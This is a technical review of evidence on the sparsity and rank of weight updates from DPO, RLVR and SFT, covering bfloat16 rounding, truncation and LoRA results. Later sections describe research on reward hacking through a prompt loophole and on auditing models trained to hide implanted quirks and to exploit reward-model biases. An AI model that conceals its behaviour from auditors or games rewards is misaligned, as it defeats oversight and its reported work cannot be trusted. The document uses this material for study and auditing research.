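Sasaki and Sato report a very large difference between DPO and SFT in the share of near-zero entries, measured on a representative feature vector for each model. They do not state the threshold for "near zero", which matters because only their DPO features include the factor $\beta$. At the usual $\beta = 0.1$, every DPO entry shrinks tenfold before any cancellation. If the threshold is a fixed number, many entries will fall below it for that reason alone.

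We can estimate the size of this effect. Assume a fixed threshold, $\beta = 0.1$, normally distributed entries, and chosen and rejected gradients that are independent and equally large, so that nothing cancels. The SFT figure then determines what the DPO figure would be:

| Model | SFT, near zero | DPO, near zero | DPO, expected with no cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.9% | 91.3% | 27% |
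| GPT-2 Medium | 4.3% | 94.8% | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 16.4% | 92.5% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 19.7% | 90.9% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 13.6% | 92.1% | 77% |

Under these assumptions, the factor $\beta$ could explain most or all of the difference in the three larger models, but not in GPT-2. Real gradient entries are not normally distributed, so the last column is only a rough guide. If the threshold is relative, for example a fraction of the largest entry, $\beta$ does not affect the measured difference. Anyone with the code could determine whether $\beta$ explains the difference by dividing the DPO features by $\beta$.

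The same factor affects their measure of interference between two preference tasks, which is the inner product of one task's update direction with the other's average feature vector. This was 11 to 35 times smaller for DPO than for SFT, but with $\beta = 0.1$ the scaling accounts for a factor of ten, leaving a real reduction of 1.1 to 3.5 times. They also compared which weights have the largest 1% of entries in each task, a comparison that does not depend on scale. The overlap was 11% to 25% for DPO and 49% to 68% for SFT, so DPO tasks do seem to be more separate. However, two random selections would overlap by only 0.5%, so different preference tasks still share far more of their main weights than they would by chance.

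### What the sparsity bound permits

The theorem limits the number of changed weights to the number of support pairs times the number of nonzero entries per pair. Taken literally, near-zero entries count as nonzero, and the bound then allows every weight to change. A more generous reading treats them as zeros:

| Model | Support pairs, at most | Entries not near zero | Weights that may change |
|---|---|---|---|
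| GPT-2 Small | 14 | 8.7% | 122%, so no limit |
| GPT-2 Medium | 11 | 5.2% | 57% |

The two inputs come from different datasets, so the products are approximate. With 100 training pairs, the bound would guarantee that at least 43% of GPT-2 Medium's weights stay the same. If the number of support pairs grew in proportion to the dataset, the bound at 1,000 pairs would be more than five times the number of weights in the model. For the three larger models, 12 to 14 support pairs are enough to make the bound uninformative. Real datasets contain tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, so the theorem cannot account for the measured sparsity. Other explanations, such as rounding or in-distribution data, remain possible.

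None of this limits the rank, because sparsity and rank are independent. Counting the outer products in the same decomposition, instead of the nonzero entries, would give a rank bound. With 14 support pairs of 1,000 positions each, the bound is 14,000, which again exceeds the 4,096 dimensions of a typical matrix. If each pair differed only in its last five tokens, the bound for the last layer's MLP would be 14 × 9 = 126. But this smaller bound would hold only in the maximum-margin limit, for plain gradient descent, and for unusually similar responses.

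## Rank and sparsity counted on released models

In May 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues reported the sparsity that Sasaki and Sato tried to explain. They compared public models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, before and after reinforcement learning or preference training. Most of the stored weights had not changed, yet the update to each matrix had almost full rank. Both results depend on how the released files store numbers, so the high ranks refute the low-rank view less directly than they seem to.

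### Checkpoints before and after training

Mukherjee and colleagues counted the unchanged weights at their usual tolerance of 0.00001 and at several smaller ones. The smallest, 0.00000001, amounts to asking whether the two files hold the same number. These are their results for preference-trained models:

| Method | Model | Unchanged, usual tolerance | Unchanged, smallest tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
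| DPO | Tülu 3 8B | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 70B | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| KTO | Llama 3 8B Base | 81.2% | not given |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 76.4% | 71.0% |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B Base | 86.5% | 79.5% |
| SimPO | Mistral 7B Instruct | 89.1% | 59.4% |
| SimPO | Mistral 7B Base | 91.4% | 62.6% |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B (beta) | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B (alpha) | 53.2% | 50.4% |

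SFT left 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, while training with PPO, GRPO or PRIME (a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate reasoning steps) left 68.5% to 86.0% unchanged.

The paper's headline claim is that training changes 5% to 30% of the weights, but 47% changed in the alpha version of the ORPO model, a result reported only in the appendix. The main table also gives 86.5% for the SimPO version of Llama 3 8B Instruct, which seems to be the Base model's figure copied into the wrong row.

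The tolerance makes little difference for the Tülu 8B model, but at the smallest tolerance the two Mistral SimPO models drop by almost 30 points, more than Eurus KTO does.

For four of the models, Mukherjee and colleagues also computed the rank of each update matrix. The mean rank was 99.8% of the maximum for Tülu 8B DPO, 99.2% for a Llama 3 8B model trained with KTO, 99.5% for the PRIME model and 99.4% for a GRPO model. The unchanged weights were spread fairly evenly over the layers. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that training changes a small subnetwork whose weights still span nearly the whole space available to each matrix.

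### Retraining only the changed weights

If the subnetwork is real, training it alone should give the same model. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with DPO on the Tülu data and with PRIME on mathematics problems. They trained all of a model's weights and noted which ones changed. They then trained again from the same starting weights, with the same data and settings, but set the gradients to zero for the weights that had not changed.

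The retrained models did slightly better. The DPO model averaged 41.9% on five reasoning tests, compared with 40.3% after full training, and the PRIME model scored 72.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 69.8%. The largest gain for DPO was on a set of five-option logic questions, where both the retrained and fully trained models scored close to the 20% expected from guessing. The paper gives no error bars, so the evidence that the retrained models are better is weaker than the evidence that they are no worse.

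The retrained and fully trained models also had similar weights. Within the usual tolerance, 94.0% of the weights matched for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Most of these matches were guaranteed, because retraining froze the weights that full training had left unchanged, so they kept their starting values in both models. If the two runs were as sparse as the released Tülu and PRIME models, about two thirds of the weights that full training changed matched for DPO, and about three fifths for PRIME.

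All the weights matched at a tolerance of 0.0001, but that is very loose for this kind of training. One pass through the 271,409 Tülu pairs in batches of 128 takes about 2,120 steps, with a learning rate that peaks at 0.0000005. Under Adam, a weight pushed in the same direction at every step would move by about 0.0005 over the whole run, while one pushed back and forth at random would move by only about 0.000013. By this standard, the fully trained model might also be nearly identical to the SFT model it started from.

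The experiment shows that these weights could be frozen without harm, but not that the choice of weights mattered, because it included no comparison with a random selection of the same size.

### Do different runs change the same weights?

Mukherjee and colleagues next compared which weights changed in pairs of runs. The first two comparisons used DPO runs that started from the Tülu 8B SFT model. For the third, they trained a model with DPO from the same starting point as the PRIME model. Each cell gives the share of the first run's changed weights that the second run also changed, then the share of the second run's changed weights that the first also changed.

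| Runs compared | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two random seeds | 60.5%, 60.6% | 36.7%, 36.7% |
| Tülu pairs and mathematics pairs | 26.7%, 67.1% | 14.6%, 36.7% |
| DPO and PRIME, with different seeds and data | 59.1%, 33.2% | 23.0%, 12.9% |

The overlap is well above chance in every case, but the chance figures assume that every weight is equally likely to change. Small weights in a 16-bit file change much more easily than large ones. If the smallest 40% of the weights each had a 73% chance of changing and the rest had a 12.5% chance, two unrelated runs would each change about 37% of the weights and share 61% of those, almost exactly the result for two seeds. A fairer baseline would use random weights of the same sizes as the changed ones.

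*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025), published two months after the earlier paper, looks like a restatement of it and should not count as an independent replication. It has nearly the same title, lists largely the same models, and makes the same conjecture about retraining. It also repeats the breakdown for PRIME, in which 20% of the weights ended up changed, 8% changed and then returned to their original values, and 72% never changed. Several of the algorithms supposedly studied are misnamed, with GRPO called "Gated PPO" and ORPO called "Off-Policy RLHF".

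### What bfloat16 hides

A weight stored in bfloat16 changes only if training moves it by more than about half the gap to the next representable number. For weights between about 0.008 and 0.016, the gap is 0.00006, so a weight must move by about 0.00003 before its stored value changes.

If the training software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, however, a weight can lie anywhere between two bfloat16 values, so even a small step occasionally crosses a rounding boundary. For a step of 0.000001 near a weight of 0.01, the chance is about 1 in 60. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports steps of about this size or smaller for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Of the weights that moved in a single step at 32-bit precision, only 1.27% had a different bfloat16 value afterwards.

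Most weights that look unchanged have therefore probably received updates. Mukherjee and colleagues describe 72% of the weights in the PRIME run as never updated, but they inferred this from saved checkpoints. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a direct measurement from a GRPO run on a model with 30 billion weights. In a typical step, only 0.54% of the weights stayed the same at 32-bit precision, while over 99% stayed the same in bfloat16.

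There is similar evidence for DPO. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examined DPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the weights stored directly in bfloat16, where updates that are too small are rounded away and cannot accumulate. The share of weights that changed rose roughly in proportion to the learning rate, then levelled off. If DPO acted on a fixed subnetwork, a higher learning rate would move the same weights further instead of changing more of them.

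The cleanest way to test the effect of rounding is to avoid it. Muhammad Usman Altaf first ran the fine-tuning experiments for *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* with bfloat16 weights, and 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. He then switched to 32-bit weights, and at most 0.001% of them were unchanged in every run he reports, including DPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

A rough calculation suggests that rounding could also account for the amount of sparsity in the Tülu models. Suppose that training moves every weight by a random amount with standard deviation $m$, and that the starting weights are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Half the bfloat16 gap is between 0.2% and 0.39% of a weight's size. Taking 0.28% as typical, the share of stored weights that change is

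$$\frac{2}{\pi} \arctan\left(\frac{m}{0.0028\,\sigma}\right)$$

The share is 19% with $\sigma = 0.015$ and $m = 0.000013$, the estimate for the DPO run above. Using batches of 32 instead of 128 quadruples the number of training steps, so $m$ doubles and the share rises to 35%. In the released Tülu 8B model, 24% of the weights changed at the smallest tolerance. The seed comparison used batches of 32, and 36.7% of the weights changed at the usual tolerance.

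The agreement is partly luck, since this $\sigma$ is a guess and the calculation assumes a constant learning rate. But in this calculation the files look sparse even though training moves every weight and favours none.

### From a rank-one change to a nearly full-rank file

Rounding can also greatly increase the rank of an update. Suppose that training adds 0.00002 to every entry of this matrix:

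$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.003 & 0.01 & 0.02 \\ -0.02 & 0.003 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & -0.01 & 0.003 \end{pmatrix}$$

The true change has rank one, because all its rows are equal. Near 0.003 the bfloat16 gap is 0.000015, so the three diagonal entries each move up by one gap. The other six are too large for the change to register. The stored change is therefore

$$0.000015 \times \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

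Two thirds of the weights are unchanged and the rank has risen from one to three, the maximum.

The same thing happens at realistic sizes. Suppose training again makes a uniform change to a 4096-by-4096 matrix, and the change registers in a random 20% of the entries, by one unit each. By random matrix theory, the largest singular value of the stored change is about 819, and the others range from about 51 down to nearly zero. With PyTorch's default tolerance, about 99% of the singular values count towards the numerical rank.

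A rank-one change would thus appear in the released file as an update with 80% sparsity and 99% of full rank, close to what Mukherjee and colleagues measured for Tülu 8B DPO. Its stable rank would be about 5, compared with 1,024 for Gaussian noise, so stable rank would still reveal the dominant direction. Real changes are more complicated than a uniform shift, and the example shows only that numerical rank computed from bfloat16 files can't rule out that DPO's true update has rank one.

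Altaf checked how much of a real DPO update could be rounding error, using the SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. In the difference between the checkpoints, 39% of the entries were exactly zero, and the rank was 91% of full rank, counting singular values above 1% of the largest. He then simulated the rounding error in both files and found that only 13% of the update's directions were stronger than the strongest direction in the simulated error. The simulation somewhat exaggerates the error, because a weight that barely moves rounds the same way in both files. Even so, most of the directions counted in the 91% could come from rounding when the weights were stored.

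### The directions that updates avoid

*The Path Not Taken*, published in late 2025, accepts that rounding produces the visible zeros but argues that something else determines their location. Nearly all of its evidence comes from RLVR. The researchers replaced the fixed tolerance with one that scales with the weight, so that a weight counts as unchanged only if its bfloat16 value is identical. By this test, RLVR left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity.

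They argue against rounding as the main cause partly on the grounds that their training software accumulates gradients and keeps the optimizer's state in 32 bits. Rounding could still produce the zeros, because the released checkpoint is in bfloat16, which hides any total weight change smaller than half the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values.

Their better argument is that the changes follow a pattern. In five RLVR runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, the changed weights in one layer formed stripes along rows or columns. The changed weights also overlapped across runs more than expected by chance, even though the runs used different data and algorithms.

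The researchers think training avoids what they call principal weights. They find these by rebuilding each original matrix from its leading singular directions and marking the largest entries of the result. RLVR changed fewer principal weights, and more of the smallest weights, than would be expected by chance. But principal weights tend to be large, so rounding would hide more of their changes even if training moved every weight equally. When the researchers excluded small weights from the principal set, its overlap with the changed weights fell further, which would also be expected if rounding were the cause. They did not compare principal weights with other weights of the same size.

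They also rotated the value and output matrices in two layers, and reordered the attention heads in one of them, without changing the model's output. In these layers, the positions of the weights changed by training no longer matched those from an ordinary run. The researchers take this as strong causal evidence that the pretrained model's structure steers the updates. But rotation also changes which entries are small, and reordering the heads moves entries to new positions, so rounding would again produce the same mismatch.

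An experiment with frozen weights separates the two explanations better. After 320 steps of RLVR, the model with 1.5 billion weights averaged 57.4 on four mathematics benchmarks when all its weights were trained, 53.8 when only the principal half were trained, and 55.4 when only the other half were trained. The gap of 1.6 points between the halves supports the researchers' view, but it is small. Training a random 74% of the weights gave a score of 55.3, compared with 56.2 for an equally large set chosen according to their theory. Freezing a random quarter of the weights evidently lowers the score only slightly, which makes the successful retraining by Mukherjee and colleagues less surprising.

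The evidence on preference training consists of two models, DPO and SimPO versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. In both, the singular values of the weight matrices barely changed and their leading directions hardly rotated, as after RLVR. The researchers' theory explains this partly by the limited change in the model's output at each step of training on its own samples, which doesn't apply directly to DPO on a fixed dataset. There is also a simpler explanation. If $\theta$ is the largest angle by which the leading $k$ directions of $W_0$ rotate, a standard theorem says that

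$$\sin \theta \le \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2}{s_k(W_0) - s_{k+1}(W_0)}$$

where $s_k(W_0)$ is the $k$-th singular value of the original matrix. The bound depends only on the size of the update, so any small enough update leaves the leading directions almost unrotated, whichever way it points.

Altaf compared real updates with random ones of equal size in seven pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models. Both kinds changed the entropy-based effective rank of the full weight matrices by at most 0.5%, but the random updates changed it 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as the real ones. Post-training therefore seems to preserve the spectrum more than chance would. However, a model's behaviour can change greatly even when its spectrum barely changes. In one of the models, a random update of this kind reduced accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 59.5% to about 4%.

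Even if preference training avoids the leading directions of the original weights, that does not determine the rank of its update. A rank-one update and an update with thousands of equally strong directions could both avoid them.

### What near-full rank rules out

The rank counts by Mukherjee and colleagues show that the difference between the released Tülu SFT and DPO models cannot be stored exactly as a few directions per matrix, as a LoRA adapter of small rank can. If "low-rank" means low numerical rank in the released files, preference training does not produce low-rank updates.

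The counts can't show what rank the update had before rounding, but Altaf's DPO run with 32-bit weights provides some evidence. He trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 preference pairs, and 96.6% of the update's singular values exceeded 1% of the largest, compared with 99.6% for noise. So DPO can produce thousands of weak directions across a model's matrices even when the weights aren't stored in bfloat16. This result comes from one small model, though a second run with a different seed and data sample gave almost the same stable rank.

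The same update had a stable rank of 5.3% of the maximum, compared with 43.6% for noise. Its strongest direction held 5.8% of the energy, about ten times the share of the strongest direction in noise. Capturing 90% of the energy took 54% of the directions, compared with 72% for noise. A few directions were much stronger than the rest, but the rest together held most of the energy. A few directions could therefore produce most of the change in behaviour even though the update has near-full numerical rank. To test this, researchers have to remove the weaker directions and run the model.

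## How few directions reproduce the effect of training

In October 2025, Cai and colleagues tested fully trained models after removing their weaker directions. Models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics solved almost as many problems as before with only one direction left per matrix, but the only DPO model did much worse on the same test. Other researchers use LoRA to limit the rank before training starts and check whether the model learns less. This answers a different question, because it restricts the training itself rather than its result. Most experiments of both kinds concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

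### One direction per matrix after reinforcement learning

In models with 7 to 32 billion weights, Cai and colleagues kept only one direction of each matrix's update and scaled it up to match the norm of the full update. On mathematics and science benchmarks, the truncated models reached an average of 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy.

The result also held outside mathematics. A model with 4 billion weights learned Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card game, by playing against itself. It then won 65% of its games against one of Google's smaller models. With one direction per matrix, it won 62%.

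The scope of the experiments is unclear. Cai and colleagues count eight models and seven algorithms in the abstract, but 13 models and ten algorithms in the introduction. The ten algorithms seem to include SFT, DPO and two kinds of distillation (training a model to imitate a stronger one). The average of 99.17% can't include all ten, because some scored below 3%.

The 99.17% figure is a share of final accuracy, although the abstract describes it as a share of the gains. The distinction matters little for the headline result. In a run with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 35.45 after 5% of training to 53.38 at the end. A shortfall of 0.83% in that run would be about 0.4 points, compared with a total gain of at least 18.

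### What amplification adds

In the DAPO model, the top direction held 19.3% of the update's norm on average, so matching the full norm meant scaling it to about five times its trained strength. When Cai and colleagues varied the strength, accuracy rose quickly and peaked at about 70% of the full norm, which would be 3.6 times the trained strength for the DAPO model.

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, conclude that the top direction of an RLVR update would be too weak to have an effect without amplification. They found that most of the update's energy lies in the other directions, which fits the near-full numerical ranks that Mukherjee and colleagues measured.

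The weaker directions seem to have some of the same effect as the top one. Cai and colleagues tested other single directions, and several with large singular values improved reasoning substantially, though less than the top one. If five directions each raised the log-odds of a useful opening phrase by 1, training would raise them by 5 in total, and amplifying any one direction fivefold would do the same. The truncation test would then succeed, even though the trained model relied on all five.

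Much of what reinforcement learning taught these models may also have been simple to encode. Cai and colleagues had a truncated model write the first 20 tokens of each answer, about one sentence, and the base model write the rest. This brought the base model close to the fully trained model's performance. The typical changes were openings such as "Alright" and words that mark a change of course, such as "Wait", which led the base model to use reasoning it was already capable of. A single direction could plausibly encode a change like this, but it is less clear that one could encode everything in a broad preference dataset, such as when to refuse, how long to write and which claims to qualify.

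Ye and colleagues argue that one direction dominates because each token's gradient has rank one, but the sum of these gradients over many tokens need not have low rank. They also argue that the weaker directions are not noise, because their singular values decline almost linearly after a spike and a rapid initial drop. But the singular values of a square matrix of pure noise decline in much the same way, so one strong direction plus noise would produce a similar curve. The curve therefore can't show whether the weaker directions matter.

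### The same test on a DPO model

In their appendix, Cai and colleagues included a DPO model, which they trained from Qwen3-8B-Base on roughly 10,000 preference pairs about steps in mathematical solutions. This table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy. The model trains on its own responses in on-policy distillation and on a stronger model's responses in ordinary distillation.

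| Directions kept | DAPO | DPO | On-policy distillation | SFT | Ordinary distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 62.25% | 56.40% | 2.50% | 1.50% |
| 1% | 100% | 71.50% | 64.50% | 3.00% | 2.50% |
| 10% | 100% | 74.50% | 71.50% | 4.00% | 3.00% |
| 30% | 100% | 83.25% | 77.00% | 8.00% | 3.50% |
| 50% | 100% | 88.25% | 80.25% | 12.25% | 3.50% |
| 90% | 100% | 93.25% | 89.25% | 46.75% | 23.25% |

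Cai and colleagues say that DPO shows a clear low-rank structure, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. One direction was not enough to reproduce the effect of DPO. Accuracy kept rising as they restored more directions, and was still almost 7% short with 90% of them restored.

Even the 62.25% may not represent any recovered improvement, because the untouched base model might score higher. For example, it would if it solved 50% of the problems and the DPO model solved 75%. These accuracies are hypothetical but plausible, since a model trained from the same base in a different reinforcement learning run scored 57.25% on MATH-500 after a tenth of its training.

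The contrast with SFT is also less clear than it looks. A score of 2.5% is probably far below the base model's, so the reconstruction must have damaged the model. SFT's top direction held 7.7% of the norm, so the test amplified it thirteenfold, and SFT's updates were already about a thousand times larger than DAPO's. The amplified direction may have been too large for the model to work. Repeating the test without amplification would show whether SFT's top direction is useful.

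But amplification can't explain the SFT score at 90%, because there is almost nothing to rescale at that level. If the update resembled noise, the weakest tenth of the directions would hold at most about 3% of its energy, yet removing them cut accuracy by more than half. Either the SFT model depended on very weak directions, or some other part of the reconstruction went wrong.

The share of norm in the leading directions does not predict these results. Ordinary distillation had a higher share than DPO in the top direction (12.6% against 11.4%) and in the top 1% (29.3% against 24.1%), but it recovered almost nothing. So if DPO is closer to reinforcement learning than to SFT here, more concentrated updates are not the reason.

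This result comes from one model, trained and tested on mathematics. There appears to be no published test of this kind on a model fully fine-tuned with DPO or KTO on ordinary preferences, such as which of two answers is more helpful or more polite.

### What the truncated models lose

A truncated model can match the original in mathematics but differ from it elsewhere. Ye and colleagues tested five models before and after truncation. In the four trained only with RLVR, scores fell by 3.8 to 4.5 points on SafetyBench, which asks multiple-choice questions about safety, and by 2.6 to 3.1 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Instruction-following scores fell in three of these models and rose in the fourth. The fifth model had also gone through SFT, and its SafetyBench score rose from 45 to 66 after truncation.

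Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions preserve the model's other abilities. But removing a direction only returns the weights along it to their original values, and the original model already had those abilities. One of the four models apparently started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 78.3 on SafetyBench. The score was 77.4 after RLVR and 73.2 after truncation, which is lower than the original model's. Amplifying the top direction could have caused the loss, or truncation could have discarded small changes that had offset that direction's side effects. Truncating without amplification would again help to distinguish these explanations.

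They also truncated during training, replacing the accumulated update with its top direction every ten steps. On two models, the reward on training problems ended up well below that of ordinary GRPO, but accuracy on test problems was only slightly lower. They infer that the weaker directions mostly help the model fit its training problems, which they call implicit reward overfitting. The truncated models again did worse on SafetyBench.

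### Does the top direction move in a straight line?

Cai and colleagues' other main claim is that the top direction evolves almost linearly during training, with a mean R² (the share of variation that a fitted line explains) of 0.914. According to their appendix, they used the direction at each checkpoint to predict the model's accuracy at that checkpoint. The R² therefore measures the fit to accuracy, not how closely the direction follows a straight path.

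A high R² is also almost guaranteed, because each direction has thousands of entries and there are far fewer checkpoints. The regression can nearly always fit the accuracy with some combination of entries. With 20 checkpoints and directions of 4,096 entries, unrelated random vectors would give an R² of about 0.99, so the reported 0.914 is not evidence of a straight path.

Forecasting later checkpoints is a better test. In RLVR runs on four models, Chen and colleagues fitted a linear trend to the top directions of the first ten checkpoints and used it to predict the next five. For more than half of the updates, R² was below zero, meaning the forecast was worse than guessing the average.

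Linear forecasts can still be useful, because a model can work even if some of its matrices are wrong. Cai and colleagues stopped training 40% of the way through and used their forecasts in place of the rest, extrapolating the top directions to the point where the regression predicted full accuracy.

| Method | Average at 40% of training | After extrapolation | Fully trained | Share of remaining gain |
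|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.30 | 53.31 | 53.38 | 99% |
| GRPO | 45.30 | 49.42 | 51.52 | 66% |
| RLOO | 46.44 | 48.52 | 50.82 | 47% |

RLOO is another reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The forecast reached about 96% of final accuracy for GRPO and RLOO, but it recovered only about half to two thirds of the improvement those runs had yet to make. Its success may also come partly from tuning, since the regression used test accuracy on MATH-500, one of the six benchmarks in the averages.

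Chen and colleagues found that the top direction's share of the sum of singular values rises early in training, and rises further under LoRA than in full fine-tuning. They take this to mean that LoRA makes the top direction more dominant. Some of the difference arises because a LoRA update has only a few singular values to sum. In matrix (a) from earlier, keeping only the 16 strongest directions would raise the top direction's share from 2.4% to 87%, even though the top direction itself would not change.

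The stability of the direction may also depend on what the model is learning. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole that let it earn the reward without solving the problem. They compared the top output direction at step 20 with that at step 80, both in this run and in a run without such hacking. The average cosine similarity between the two steps was around 0.8 in the clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in the hacking run, where it fell below 0.1 in some layers. Even a similarity of 0.8 corresponds to a turn of 37 degrees, so the direction also changed considerably in the clean run.

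Deng and colleagues then took a trusted direction for each matrix from a short period of clean supervised training, and projected every later gradient onto it. With ordinary training, the true success rate reached 0.505, then fell to zero by the second epoch as the model learned the loophole. With the projection, the rate peaked at 0.522 and was still 0.514 after two epochs. This suggests that a single output direction per matrix can be enough to keep a model solving problems without using the loophole. But the nearly flat curve could also mean that the restricted model was learning very little. Deng and colleagues tested only one small model and describe the study as preliminary.

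### Truncation as an auditing tool

Model auditing gives some evidence of how different training data affect the leading direction. AuditBench is a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden quirks, such as deferring too readily to users. Its developers implanted the quirks with LoRA, using either synthetic documents that described the quirk or chat transcripts that demonstrated it. They then used SFT or KTO to train the models not to admit to their quirks.

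Researchers who study auditing reduced each of these updates to its top direction and gave the resulting models 15 prompts about unusual behaviour. An investigator model read the answers and listed ten possible quirks, and it succeeded if the list included the true one. It succeeded in 85% to 98% of attempts for quirks implanted with documents, but in only 18% to 38% for those implanted with transcripts.

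Most of the matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the top direction held at least half of the energy and amplification is not an issue. But truncation did not reproduce the behaviour of the finished models, which concealed their quirks, while many of the truncated models revealed them. The researchers suggest that the top direction carries the quirk and the weaker ones carry the training to hide it, though they stress that this is speculative. If they are right, a preference method such as KTO can have an important effect on behaviour through directions that a rank-one summary would discard.

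The training data clearly matter, but rank may not fully explain why. Updates from documents had lower stable ranks than those from transcripts, but the documents also described the models' quirks explicitly. A model that can't describe its quirk won't confess to it, whatever the rank of the update. Before the training to conceal their quirks, models trained on documents confessed in 59% of cases, compared with 10.5% for models trained on transcripts.

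One direction also failed on a model with many quirks. The researchers truncated a LoRA adapter trained to exploit 52 biases of reward models. The investigator identified none of the biases when the adapter kept only its top direction, and three when it kept two or three directions. Training on a real preference dataset is more like this case than like AuditBench, since such a dataset rewards many behaviours at once.

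### Limiting the rank before training

The best-known evidence for training at very low rank is Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025. It compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best learning rate for each. Rank-one LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak reward with both methods on two datasets, and Qwen3-8B-Base trained almost identically at different ranks on a larger, harder dataset.

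In supervised training, by contrast, high-rank adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning on the Tülu 3 SFT data and a set of reasoning examples, but low-rank adapters began to fall behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank, apparently because they ran out of capacity.

Thinking Machines Lab explains the contrast by how much information each kind of training supplies. In the policy-gradient algorithms it used, the update from one response is

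$$G = A\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

where the advantage $A$ measures how much better the response did than others to the same prompt. The model wrote the response itself, so the response contains no new information about what earns a reward. Only $A$ does. If $A$ takes one of $B$ possible values, each response supplies at most $\log_2 B$ bits, or one bit when there are two values. A supervised example supplies information with every token, at very roughly one bit each.

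If each response supplies at most about one bit, 10,000 problems with 32 responses each would supply at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-one adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable parameters, and other research suggests that a network can store around two bits per parameter. The adapter should therefore have enough capacity, at about 6 million bits. The one-bit bound applies to policy gradients with a single reward at the end of each response, and the researchers note that other reinforcement learning algorithms could learn more from each response.

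They did not run DPO, but we can extend the argument to it. At the first step, swapping the labels on a preference pair only reverses the sign of its gradient, so each label supplies at most one bit. The labels on the 271,409 pairs used for Tülu 3 8B would supply at most 271,409 bits, far below the capacity of a rank-one adapter. However, the responses in a preference dataset often come from other models, and their text can also carry information, as SFT examples do. The estimate suggests, but does not prove, that a low rank can be enough for DPO.

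The argument is also based on a count of bits rather than directions. A rank-one adapter has so many trainable numbers because it has a separate pair of directions for each of more than 200 matrices. The calculation does not show that a single direction per matrix is the natural way to store what the model learns.

### LoRA experiments with DPO

Direct evidence on DPO at a limited rank is much weaker. In *Low Stable-Rank Structure in LoRA-DPO Adapters on Pythia 70M–1B*, Basu trained adapters for 800 steps on 2,000 pairs from Anthropic HH, using four sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models. The adapters' stable rank averaged 3.6 and stayed between roughly 3 and 4, even though the largest model's hidden states were four times as wide as the smallest's.

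Basu compares this with a stable rank of 128 for a random adapter, but that is the adapters' maximum rank and is too high a baseline. The product of two random matrices has unequal singular values, so its stable rank would be lower, about 40 to 70 for square matrices of these widths. The trained adapters are still far more concentrated than random ones, but by a factor of 11 to 19 instead of 35.

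Basu also trained the same adapters with ordinary language modelling, using only the chosen responses, and found a similarly low stable rank. On this evidence, a stable rank of 3 or 4 is not specific to preferences. It could come from LoRA, from the short training run, or from a component that all hidden states share, which can make even a gradient with random errors nearly rank-one. *Stable Rank as an Overfitting Signature in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, a related post, hypothesises that DPO produces a lower stable rank than language modelling, and that the rank falls further as the model overfits. The post describes a test of this but gives no results.

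Basu also reports that the leading directions of the DPO and language-modelling adapters overlapped three to five times as much as chance. In the model with 1 billion weights, the expected overlap between two random sets of five directions is 5/2,048, or 0.24%. Three to five times that is about 1%, so the leading directions of the two adapters were almost entirely different.

The stable rank of 3.6 may not be a final value either. The loss was still falling when training stopped, and Basu saved no earlier checkpoints to show whether the stable rank had settled. The study used one dataset and one LoRA configuration, so it can't show what would happen with a higher or lower maximum rank. Training only the models' bias terms, which changes no weight matrix, reduced the loss about 16% as much as LoRA did.

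Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, found that limiting the rank hurt performance. They trained a model about the size of GPT-2 to recognise paraphrases and to continue Shakespearean sonnets, using SFT, DPO, or both in sequence. Full fine-tuning consistently beat LoRA, and LoRA did not save time on their hardware. DPO added only small gains over SFT, so most of the gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA probably reflects how well LoRA handled the supervised task. This fits the finding that supervised training needs more capacity.

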